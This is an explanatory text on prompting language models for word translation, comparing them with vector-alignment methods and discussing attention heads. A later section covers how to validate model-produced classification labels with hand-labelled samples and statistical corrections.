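A translation must have the right meaning and be in the right language, and prompted models can fail at either. Researchers studied word translation, under the name bilingual lexicon induction, long before prompting, and prompted models are still usually compared with their older method.

### Aligning two sets of word vectors

The older method needs plenty of text in each language but few or no translations. A program gives every word one fixed vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. "Dog" ends up near "cat" in English, and "chien" near "chat" in French. If the two sets of vectors have roughly the same shape, the program can rotate one onto the other. Given a seed dictionary of known pairs with vectors x_i and z_i, the simplest version looks for the rotation W that brings the pairs closest together:

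W = argmin_W Σ_i ‖W x_i − z_i‖²

To translate a new word with vector x, the program computes Wx and picks the word in the other language whose vector is nearest. Some words have vectors close to many others and would be chosen too often, so a common correction lowers their scores, much as label calibration lowers the score of a label the model is biased towards.

The weak point is the assumption that the two sets have the same shape. El Mekki, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues (2023) explain in *ProMap* that this assumption often fails for languages with little text, or when the texts in the two languages cover different subjects. Arabic dialects are a typical case.

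### Eighteen models and two benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran the first systematic test of prompting for word translation in 2023, with 18 open models of 0.3 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 102 prompt templates, chose the best ones for each model on German–French and used them for all other language pairs. Each model produced five candidate continuations, and the program took the first word that appeared in the target language's vocabulary list. This check raises the models' scores a little because it removes some answers in the wrong language.

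The study compared the language models with two vector methods. VecMap can start without a dictionary, while ContrastiveBLI needs one but had the best published scores at the time. The table gives P@1 in %, averaged over the 20 directions between English, French, German, Italian and Russian. LLaMA 13B, a Meta model from 2023, was the best of the 18 language models.

| Method | No dictionary | 1,000 known pairs | 5,000 known pairs |
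|---|---|---|---|
| VecMap | 46.6 | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| ContrastiveBLI | – | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, no demonstrations | 48.7 | – | – |
| LLaMA 13B, five random pairs | – | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| LLaMA 13B, five similar pairs | – | 57.9 | 60.2 |

LLaMA gains 11.5 points from demonstrations. Five random word pairs provide 8 of those points, enough to match a vector method trained on all 5,000 pairs. Choosing pairs whose source words resemble the new word adds another 3.4 points, but requires having the whole dictionary to search. For the two models tested with different numbers of pairs, a single pair added about 5 points, and the gains levelled off at around five pairs.

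Instruction tuning didn't help here. Although mT0's training tasks included translation, the largest mT0 model scored 38.1% with similar pairs, compared with 52.8% for its base model, mT5. The three smallest mT0 models did worse with demonstrations than without. That is probably peculiar to mT0, since this fits poorly with what later chat models can do.

The vector methods stayed ahead on Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian. With 1,000 known word pairs, ContrastiveBLI averaged 43.4% and LLaMA 13B averaged 40.7%. Nearly all of that gap comes from translation into Hungarian, where LLaMA was 6 to 8 points behind. LLaMA was about level when translating from Hungarian and slightly ahead when translating into Bulgarian. So it could recognise Hungarian words fairly well but had more trouble producing them. With no known pairs, LLaMA fell well behind, scoring 28.8% against 36.8% for VecMap.

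### One prompt worked through

Suppose the word to translate is "gušter", Croatian for "lizard". The program looks up its vector, finds the five nearest Croatian words in the seed dictionary and puts them in the prompt. In one of Li and colleagues' templates, the result looks like this:

```
The Croatian word štakor in English is rat.
The Croatian word zmija in English is snake.
The Croatian word zvijer in English is beast.
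The Croatian word kornjača in English is turtle.
The Croatian word majmun in English is monkey.
The Croatian word gušter in English is
```

Asked to translate a Croatian word, LLaMA 13B answered "gusher" with no demonstrations and "lizard" with five demonstrations that were all animal words. "Gusher" only looks like the Croatian word, and the demonstrations presumably narrowed the choice to another animal.

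Demonstrations may also make it clearer which language the new word is in. LLaMA's zero-shot template named the source language, yet the model translated Italian "velo" (veil) as "bicycle", which would be right for French "vélo". It translated Croatian "sove" (owls) as "slept", and "sove" means "sleep" in Norwegian. With five demonstrations, it translated both words correctly. Any Croatian or Italian pairs could provide this cue, which may be why random pairs bring most of the gain.

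Demonstrations also make some correct answers wrong. From Italian to English, they corrected 272 of LLaMA's answers and spoiled 87. From Croatian, they corrected 345 and spoiled 85. In a typical failure, LLaMA translated "scopre" ("discovers") as "discover", apparently copying it from the pair scoprire → discover in the prompt.

Li and colleagues give "eventuale" as a second case of copying. The prompt contained possibile → possible, and LLaMA answered "possible", but the answer key has "eventual". "Eventuale" means "possible", and "eventual" is a false friend, so the demonstrations led the model to a correct answer that was scored as an error. The same happened with Croatian "odgođena", for which the key lists "postponed" but not "delayed". The true numbers of spoiled answers are therefore probably lower than 87 and 85.

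Models learn to copy words before they learn to translate them. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and tested it at 200 points during training, each time with five demonstrations. Wrongly copied words, either the source word or a word from the demonstrations, peaked at 56% of its outputs. The model first translated words that share no tokens with their translation only after about 11 billion tokens of training.

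Copying only part of a word can also cause errors. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, the model copied the first token, "irr", and continued it as "irréparable". Copying is sometimes correct. "Ala" means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian, and 4.4% of the word pairs in the test were identical in this way. The finished model still got only 32.1% right, so larger models may copy much less.

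### Demonstrations that the model writes itself

A user without a dictionary can have the model make one. In *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation*, Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2024) had a model translate the 5,000 most frequent words of each language with a zero-shot prompt, then translate each answer back. They kept only the pairs where the back-translation matched the original word. For each test word, they put the five most similar pairs into a few-shot prompt. The table gives P@1 as a percentage.

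| Method | Five well-resourced languages | Bulgarian, Catalan, Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| Best vector method without a dictionary | 48.6 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot | 49.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, self-made demonstrations | 61.8 | 45.5 |

These demonstrations were about as good as real ones. The older LLaMA 13B scored 59.7% on the well-resourced languages with pairs it made itself, compared with 57.9% when it could draw on 1,000 real pairs and 60.2% with 5,000.

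The demonstrations probably helped by showing that the answer should be one word in a particular language, since the model can't have learned new vocabulary from its own answers. This would fit Min and colleagues' results with random labels. The model's self-made pairs were not all correct. In a sample of 50 English–German pairs, 40 matched Google Translate.

Translating back removes some of the bad pairs. Across six translation directions, Llama 2 13B scored 46.3% without demonstrations, 55.1% with unchecked pairs and 59.3% with checked pairs. But the check can't catch a word that the model copies in both directions. LLaMA 13B once gave "slap" as the English for Croatian "slap", which means "waterfall". If it also copied "slap" back into Croatian, the pair would pass.

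### 2,746 languages

Bulgarian, Catalan and Hungarian have far more written text than most languages. In *ChiKhaPo*, Chang and Bafna (2025) combined public dictionaries to test word translation to and from English in 2,746 languages. They prompted six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters.

Their scoring is more lenient than plain P@1. Into English, an answer counts if it matches a listed translation, is another form of it, contains it or is a synonym in WordNet. Out of English, they score each word w of the other language by its K English translations e_1 to e_K:

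s(w) = (1/K) Σ_i α(e_i)

Here α(e_i) is 1 if the model translates e_i with any word the dictionary lists for it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dictionary gives "house" and "home" for French "maison". If the model translates "house" as "maison" but "home" with an unlisted word, "maison" scores 0.5. A language's score is the average over its words, and a model's score is the average over languages, so a language with a few thousand speakers counts as much as French.

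The models scored higher when translating into English than out of it. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because Chang and Bafna had no WordNet for most of the other languages and so could accept synonyms only in English. But Li and colleagues used one scoring rule for both directions, and LLaMA still had trouble producing Hungarian, which suggests that translating into English is easier for the models.

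The advantage doesn't seem to hold for languages that a model handles well. On the five well-resourced languages, LLaMA 13B with similar pairs scored 69.0% translating from English and 62.4% translating into it.

Scores also depend heavily on how much text is available in a language. Chang and Bafna used the number of Wikipedia articles as a rough measure of this and found that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of that number. Most languages with little text score poorly, those in the middle do much better, and extra text adds little for the largest languages. Indo-European languages scored higher than other families on every task. The best model on most tasks was aya-101, the largest of the six, which was instruction-tuned in 101 languages.

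Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, looked for a similar measure inside the model's vocabulary. They counted how many different tokens 3,000 sentences of a language use, as a share of all the tokens the model has:

TAR = number of different tokens used / size of the vocabulary

This "token activation rate" is 1.63% for Arabic in one Qwen3 model (2,469 of 151,669 tokens). The correlation between this rate and sentence translation quality was between 0.47 and 0.72 for 14 of the 15 model configurations compared, and 0.32 for the other. A low rate could reflect a lack of training text or a tokenizer that splits the language into very small pieces.

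Qian and Scherrer also found lower quality for language pairs without English. That comparison is less certain because the test sentences for those pairs came from different collections, such as talks and Swiss government texts.

Models seem to translate a single word better when the prompt includes a sentence containing it. Chang and Bafna's models generally scored higher with this context, but the test covers only 525 languages and uses a different set of words. Models probably also perform better in languages with enough running text to supply these sentences, so the size of the gain is unclear.

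Word translation scores also predict sentence translation scores well. Across the languages with both kinds of data, the correlation was 0.873 for translation into English and 0.769 for translation from English, which correspond to about 76% and 59% of the variation. Chang and Bafna suggest using word scores as a substitute where no translated sentences exist. This is reasonable, but the correlation comes from roughly 200 comparatively well-documented languages and may be weaker for the other 2,500.

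### Meaning and language inside the model

A model seems to handle the meaning and the target language with largely separate attention heads. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, showed this for sentences by damaging few-shot prompts in two ways. One version gave correct translations in a mixture of languages, so the prompt no longer indicated the target language. The other gave unrelated sentences in the right language as answers. They then scored each head by how much it repaired the damage, much as Todd and colleagues did for function vectors.

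Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect in either test, and the two groups shared few heads. Lasnier and colleagues call them language heads and translation heads. They averaged the outputs of the top 1% of each group and added these to a prompt that contained only the source sentence. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one group gave poor results.

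The effect of disabling the heads depended on the direction of translation. When Gemma translated out of English without the top 1% of its language heads, it mixed several languages in one sentence. When it translated into English without them, it still wrote in English. Disabling the translation heads did more damage in that direction, leaving output that was still in English but no longer a good translation. Lasnier and colleagues infer that English is the model's default and that it needs the language heads to override it.

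Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 5% of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B mattered much for translating a single word. Some of these heads attend to the source word, some to signals such as the name of the target language, and some to neighbouring tokens. Pairs of translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their important heads.

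Lasnier and colleagues examined the same model and found that four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads were language heads. The other, which Zhang and colleagues had ranked first, had almost no effect. The damaged prompt probably explains much of this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing", so they would mostly find heads that carry the language.

For translation, the method for finding function vectors should instead favour heads that carry the meaning, because the shuffled prompts that researchers use to find the heads still have every answer in the target language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found this in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*. They built vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish pairs and added them to prompts with 120 new English words.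 Each vector moved the correct translations up the ranking in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

For "password", the vector raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 0.214 in Llama 3.2 3B and slightly raised the probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words. The vectors for different target languages shared six to eight of their top ten heads. But a word can rise in rank without becoming the model's answer. As Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word that climbs from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still far from the top.

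### The right meaning in the wrong language

This division of labour could explain why a model sometimes gives the right meaning in the wrong language. In one example from *ChiKhaPo*, a model asked for the Basque word for "win" answers "ganar", which is Spanish. Under P@1, this answer scores the same as any other mistake. Li, Korhonen and Vulić also note that models given a zero-shot prompt sometimes don't answer in the target language, especially when that language has little text.

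In one of their earlier results, which may be an extreme case, LLaMA 13B translated only 10.9% of words correctly from Russian to Croatian without demonstrations, but 44.6% with five. The smaller LLaMA 7B scored 34.3% without any. The larger model could evidently produce many of the Croatian words, so without demonstrations it may have been answering in Russian or another related language. A problem with the format of its answers could also explain the low score.

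In these cases, the translation heads may be working while the language heads fail. This is plausible because disabling the language heads produces text in the wrong language, but the experiments don't show that ordinary errors arise in the same way. To test that, researchers would have to collect natural errors such as "ganar" and see whether strengthening the language heads corrects them. Those heads may also be of little use for a language the model barely knows. In Lasnier and colleagues' tests, the vectors for Wolof, which has little training text, worked much less well than the others.

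Another conjecture is that models translate through English. When Llama 2 7B translated "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, layers 16 to 26 made changes that were closer to the English word than to the word in any other language. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a person thinking in their native language, but present the idea as a hypothesis. The model could instead be using a general representation of the concept, which resembles English because most of the training text was English.

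Until this is settled, users can work around the problem by naming the target language and showing a few example word pairs, all in the direction they need.

### Ambiguous words and incomplete dictionaries

As with antonyms, words with several senses are hard to score because they can have more than one correct translation. "Bank" is "banque" in French when it means a financial institution and "rive" when it means the side of a river. If the answer key includes both, a model gets full marks for either. Körner and colleagues likewise accept both "tanzen" (to dance) and "Tanz" (a dance) for "dance".

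Accepting a translation that matches any sense of a word is too generous when the prompt includes the word in a sentence. Chang and Bafna point out that their dictionaries don't mark senses, so "banque" would count as a correct translation of "bank" even in a sentence about fishing from the bank.

Missing entries cause the opposite error. Suppose a model translates 90% of words correctly, but the key contains its answer in only two thirds of those cases. Its P@1 is then

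0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60

Good models get scores close to this. In Li, Korhonen and Vulić's 2024 comparison, GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt scored only 62.6% from German to French and averaged 58.4% over six directions between large European languages. GPT-4 can probably translate more of these words than that. Some of its answers may have been in the wrong form, but many of the errors must come from the answer key. A P@1 of 60% is therefore best read as a lower limit, and small differences between models may only reflect how closely their choice of synonyms matches the dictionary's.

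The dictionaries are least reliable for the languages where users need them most. *ChiKhaPo* relies heavily on PanLex, which is known to be noisy for many languages, and some languages have only a few hundred entries. In the Basque example, the listed translation of "win" is "aurrea hartu", which is closer to "get ahead". The ordinary word is "irabazi".

Putting dictionary entries into the prompt can improve a translation, but a wrong entry can make it worse. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) reviews studies of both effects. In some cases, the program retrieved an entry that didn't fit the context. In others, the model used a more common translation instead of the term it was given. A user who adds a glossary should check that each entry has the right sense and that the model used it.

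### Models from 2026

The strongest models of 2026 are much better at translation than LLaMA 13B, though the available results cover translation in general and can't be compared with P@1 scores. *M-GATE* (2026) tested recent models on languages with few resources. The table shows normalised scores on its harder items for five of them.

| Model | Maltese | Kyrgyz | Guarani | Quechua | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
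| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, scores for Guarani, Quechua and Fijian rose by 0.09 to 0.14, while the Maltese score hardly changed. The gap between languages is narrowing but remains large.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) shows a wider gap with a harsher test, which translates a text through a sequence of languages and back to the first. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of languages with plenty of text and 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages with little text. The next best model on these African and South American languages, a large Qwen3.5, scored 43.7. Errors can build up at every step, so a single translation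 should usually be better than these scores suggest.

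## How to check prompted answers before relying on them

A published score applies to one model, one prompt and one set of texts, and may not hold if any of them changes. In Aarab's comparison, for example, Mistral-Nemo did well on long film reviews but badly on short ones. An overall score can also be high even when the model does badly on the class that matters most. Hijackings make up 0.4% of the labels in Meher's test set, so a classifier could miss every one and lose almost no accuracy. Anyone with a new task therefore has to test the prompt on their own texts.

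### A random hand-labelled sample

The basic check is to draw texts at random from those the model will classify, label them by hand without looking at the model's answers, and compare. If the model gets a share p of n texts right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 texts and a measured accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.042, so the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts.

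The same sample gives a much less precise estimate of recall for a rare class. If 5% of the texts belong to the class, a sample of 200 contains about ten of them. If the model finds eight of the ten, its estimated recall is 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points. Labelling more of the texts that the model put in the class gives a better estimate of precision, but finding the texts it missed requires searching those it put elsewhere.

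Hand labels contain errors too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models apply the same written rules. Agreement among the three researchers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. On the seven studies where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, their alpha averaged 0.28, and the models' ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

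A low score may mean the rules are unclear. In one of the harder tasks, rewriting the rules raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. It makes sense to have at least two people label some texts and settle the unclear cases before the real test. The study doesn't show that models match a trained team, though, because its human coders had no practice round and GPT-5.5 helped write the rules.

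### Choosing the prompt on other texts

Most users try several prompts and keep the best. If they use the same 200 texts to choose a prompt and to measure its accuracy, the result will be too high, because the prompt that scores best on those texts does so partly by chance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this happens even though the model learns nothing from the texts.

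Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, give an approximation for M equally good prompts tested on k texts:

inflation ≈ σ · √(2 ln M / k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single text, which is 0.3 at 90% accuracy. For 16 prompts and 200 texts, the approximation gives an inflation of 5.0 points. It overestimates when there are few prompts, and the exact average for 16 independent prompts is 3.8 points. Real prompts share many of their mistakes, which lowers the inflation further. Li and Long's guaranteed upper limit on the average inflation, √(ln M / 2k), is 8.3 points here, which is too high to be of much use. Labelling a second sample is the better solution.

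Automatic prompt improvement makes the problem worse because it reuses the same texts many times. Hu and Tang (2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction. When they used 16 items to choose between instructions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 others. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the measured gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

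Early research on few-shot prompting had a similar flaw. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that many studies put only a few examples in the prompt but used many more to choose its wording. When they chose prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models using just five labelled examples, mostly for factual questions, accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of the best prompts. Part of this gap may be inflated in the same way, because they apparently picked the best prompts using the test questions. Still, using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement, so a handful of examples is a poor basis for choosing between prompts.

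### How errors distort totals

Many users want an overall figure, such as the share of comments that are abusive. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and a model labels 90% of each class correctly. It flags 900 abusive comments and 900 harmless ones, so the measured share is 18% instead of 10%, and half the flags are wrong.

Let π be the true share, q the measured share, Se the share of abusive comments that the model flags, and Sp the share of harmless comments that it leaves alone. Then

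q = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08/0.80 = 10%.

The correction removes the bias, assuming that the model does better than guessing and that Se and Sp are the same in the full collection as in the hand-labelled sample. It still leaves a lot of uncertainty unless both values are known accurately. For a measured share of 18%, the true share is 7.7% if Sp is 88% and 12.2% if Sp is 92%. A random sample of 200 comments would contain about 180 harmless ones, enough to estimate Sp only to within about 4 points.

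Errors can also make two groups look different when they aren't. Suppose 10% of the comments are abusive on each of two forums, but Sp is 90% on one and 95% on the other because the first uses more slang. The measured shares are 18% and 13.5%. With thousands of comments from each forum, this difference would easily be statistically significant.

### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they ran the same regression on human labels and on model labels, and checked whether the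 two results agreed on statistical significance at the 5% level.

The table gives the error rates in %. False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. Missed and reversed differences are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels showed a significant difference. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
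|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

Comparing groups using random labels misses almost every real difference but rarely shows a false one. With GPT-4o's labels, the comparison showed a false difference in about a quarter of the cases where there was no real one, so the model's errors must often have differed between the groups, as in the example of the two forums.

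Accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still carried a 50% risk of this. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates close to 70%. A second team of human labellers would probably produce some of these errors too, since changing a few labels can push a borderline result either way.

A dishonest researcher could try many combinations of model and prompt and report only one that gives a significant difference. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination produced one. The number of combinations makes this figure less surprising, because each task had at least 90, and 90 independent tests with a 5% error rate would almost always produce a false positive. But the figure is still a good reason to distrust a study that reports one prompt and not how many were tried.

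### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A small hand-labelled sample can also correct an estimate directly, without separate values for Se and Sp. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator for an average. With L hand-labelled texts and U others, it is

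θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ_j g_j + (1/L) Σ_i (z_i − λ g_i)

Here g is the model's label and z is the human label, each 1 or 0. The first sum runs over the U texts that only the model labelled, and the second over the hand-labelled texts. The number λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however biased the model is.

Suppose the model flags 18% of 10,000 comments as abusive. In a separate random sample of 200, people label 11% as abusive and the model flags 20%. With the weight λ set to 1, the estimated share of abusive comments is 18 + (11 − 20) = 9%. The table compares three values of λ, with margins of error for a model that correctly labels 90% of the comments in each class.

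| λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hand labels only) | 11% | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | ±3.3 points |
| 1 | 9% | ±4.3 points |

Giving the model's labels full weight is slightly worse than ignoring them. Giving them half weight makes the 200 hand labels as useful as about 320 would be without the model. The gain is useful but small, considering that the model labelled 10,000 comments. A more accurate model would increase it.

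Prediction-powered inference also works for regressions. So does design-based supervised learning, the subject of *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which replaces the model's labels with corrected values. Nakamura and colleagues use a simple adjustment of this type:

ỹ_i = ŷ_i + (S_i/π_i) · (y_i − ŷ_i)

Here ŷ_i is the model's label, y_i is the human label, S_i is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability of choosing that text for hand-labelling. If people label a random 2% of the texts, each error they find counts 50 times, because it also represents errors in the texts nobody checked.

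This method needs the whole collection of texts from the start, and errors in the hand labels carry over into the result. The probabilities π_i must be known and above zero, so a researcher can't label only the texts that look interesting, but the probabilities can differ between texts. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label, then weights the results so that the estimate stays unbiased in large samples. The number of hand labels should be fixed in advance, because ordinary confidence intervals may fail if the decision to stop labeling depends on the data (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, 2026).

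Baumann and colleagues tested both methods. When they mixed human and model labels without correcting them, they found a statistically significant difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. The confidence-driven method reduced this rate to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it a lot. But the corrections missed real differences much more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

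On average, the lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model labels. This is odd, because with the best λ the combined estimate should be at least as precise as human labels alone. Presumably the methods lose precision when they estimate their settings from few labels. Someone who can label 1,000 texts and only wants to test one hypothesis may not need a model.

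### Sending doubtful answers to a person

These corrections improve totals but change almost none of the individual labels. To improve the labels, a user can have a person check the doubtful ones, which requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared several signals on two sentiment datasets, a topic dataset and a set of shopping searches. They measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is guessing. They also measured the expected calibration error:

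ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

This measure groups the N answers into bands b of similar confidence, with n_b answers in each, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The models answered without reasoning first. The cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Signal | Correct answer ranked higher, Qwen3-32B | Same, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ECE, Qwen3-32B | Cost, Qwen3-32B |
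|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 62% | not available | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 66% | 69% | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 69% | 71% | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 68% | 71% | 0.24 | 6.8 |
| Agreement between four runs | 57% | 58% | 0.30 | 4.0 |

None of these signals is strong. Agreement between runs was the weakest, as it was in Cook and Song's tests. Label probabilities did much better in their tests, at 76%, but those tests used other models and datasets and a different scoring rule, so it is hard to tell what made the difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, the score for its label probabilities fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it gives the label a probability near 100% whether the label is right or wrong.

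Stated confidence works with any service, but it is coarse. On SST-2, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching at least 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues solved this by averaging over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. They then had to set aside only 28.1% to reach 98%, but this method requires a service that returns token probabilities.

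The problem is worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, when simply asked for a percentage. Asking for an explanation may not help either. Thelwall and Yang cite a study in which asking ChatGPT to justify its answers raised its stated confidence even when the answers were wrong.

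Agreement between different models may be more informative than agreement between repeated runs of one model. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of their 13 models that gave a text the label 1. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with higher human agreement, disagreement between models averaged 0.075 on texts that the three people labelled identically and 0.250 on texts they labelled differently. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts that people labelled differently. These results show that disagreement between models indicates that a text is ambiguous, which isn't quite the same as indicating that a model's label is wrong.

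Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because stable answers can be consistently wrong, as Barrie and colleagues point out. If every model misunderstands a class such as Meher's "Unknown" in the same way, no measure of agreement will reveal the mistake. A person should also check a random sample of the answers that the signal marks as safe. This gives the error rate among the accepted answers, as long as the sample is separate from the texts used to set the threshold.

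For word translation, a user can flag doubtful answers by translating them back, as Li, Korhonen and Vulić did with their self-made word pairs. Someone who knows both languages should do the checking by hand, because dictionaries miss many good translations.

### When the model or the texts change

A provider can update the model behind a product name or withdraw an old version, and the same prompt may then produce different labels. Users should record the exact version, the date, the full prompt with its demonstrations in order, the settings and the rules for reading the reply. Thelwall and Yang name the dated version of GPT-4o mini that they used and the week in which they ran it. They also mention an earlier comparison of ChatGPT 4 with other models in which the tested version is unclear. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model and prompt tried, including the rejected ones.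 Users can avoid changes by a provider if they keep a copy of an open model's weights.

Rerunning the hand-labelled sample on a new version shows whether it is worse. Both versions answer the same texts, so only texts that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If d is the share of such texts, Δ is the change in accuracy and n is the sample size, the standard error of the change is √((d − Δ²)/n). Suppose 16 of 200 answers become wrong and 6 become right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, d is 0.11, and the 95% margin is 4.5 points. Two separate samples of 200 would have a margin of about 6.5 points, too wide to detect the drop. If the user then adjusts the prompt until the score on these texts recovers, the sample has been used to choose the prompt, and testing that prompt requires a new sample.

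Checking whether the texts have changed requires a fresh random sample of recent ones, because an old sample can't show this. In Meher's data, "Unknown" applied to 3.8% of incidents before 2017 and 11.5% from 2017 on. A model that handles this class badly would have become less accurate on new incidents even if neither the model nor the prompt had changed.
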